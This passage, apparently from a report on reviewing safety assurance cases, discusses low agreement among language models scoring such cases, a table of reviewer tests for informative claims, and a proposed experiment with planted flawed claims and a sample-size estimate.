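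The models barely agreed with each other when scoring the assurance cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got values from −0.16 to 0.15. This measure is strict here, because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5, and the models' average scores were fairly similar. Still, a developer who got a good score from one model could not have assumed that another would give the same score.

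The study cannot give a true hit rate or false alarm rate because there was no agreed list of the faults in the four cases. The ratings are one knowledgeable reader's opinion of the reviews.

### Which tests reviewers have tried

The table compares the tests for an informative claim with what reviewers have done in these studies.

| Test | Have reviewers tried it? |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | In part. The DeepMind reviewers needed a threshold before they could say what would count as severe harm |
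| Transplant | No |
| Removal | No. Programs do something similar with hardware designs |
| Discriminating evidence | Yes. Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried it and valued the exercise more than its results |
| Requirement quality | In part. Language models looked for ambiguous and incomplete claims |
| Arguing the opposite | Yes. The DeepMind reviewers wrote counter-cases, and language models have generated defeaters |

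Even where the answer is "yes", nobody compared reviewers who used the test with reviewers who did not. Greenwell and colleagues planned an experiment of this kind in 2006. Students and professional engineers were to look for fallacies in a set of safety arguments, one group with the list of 33 fallacies and one without it. Their paper reports no results.

The same design would suit any of the tests in the table. The researchers would plant empty and circular claims among sound ones, so they could count both misses and false alarms. Suppose reviewers normally catch 40% of the planted claims and a test raises this to 60%. An experiment would need about 95 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer looked at ten planted claims, each group would need at least ten reviewers, and probably more, because one person's ten attempts are not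 independent.
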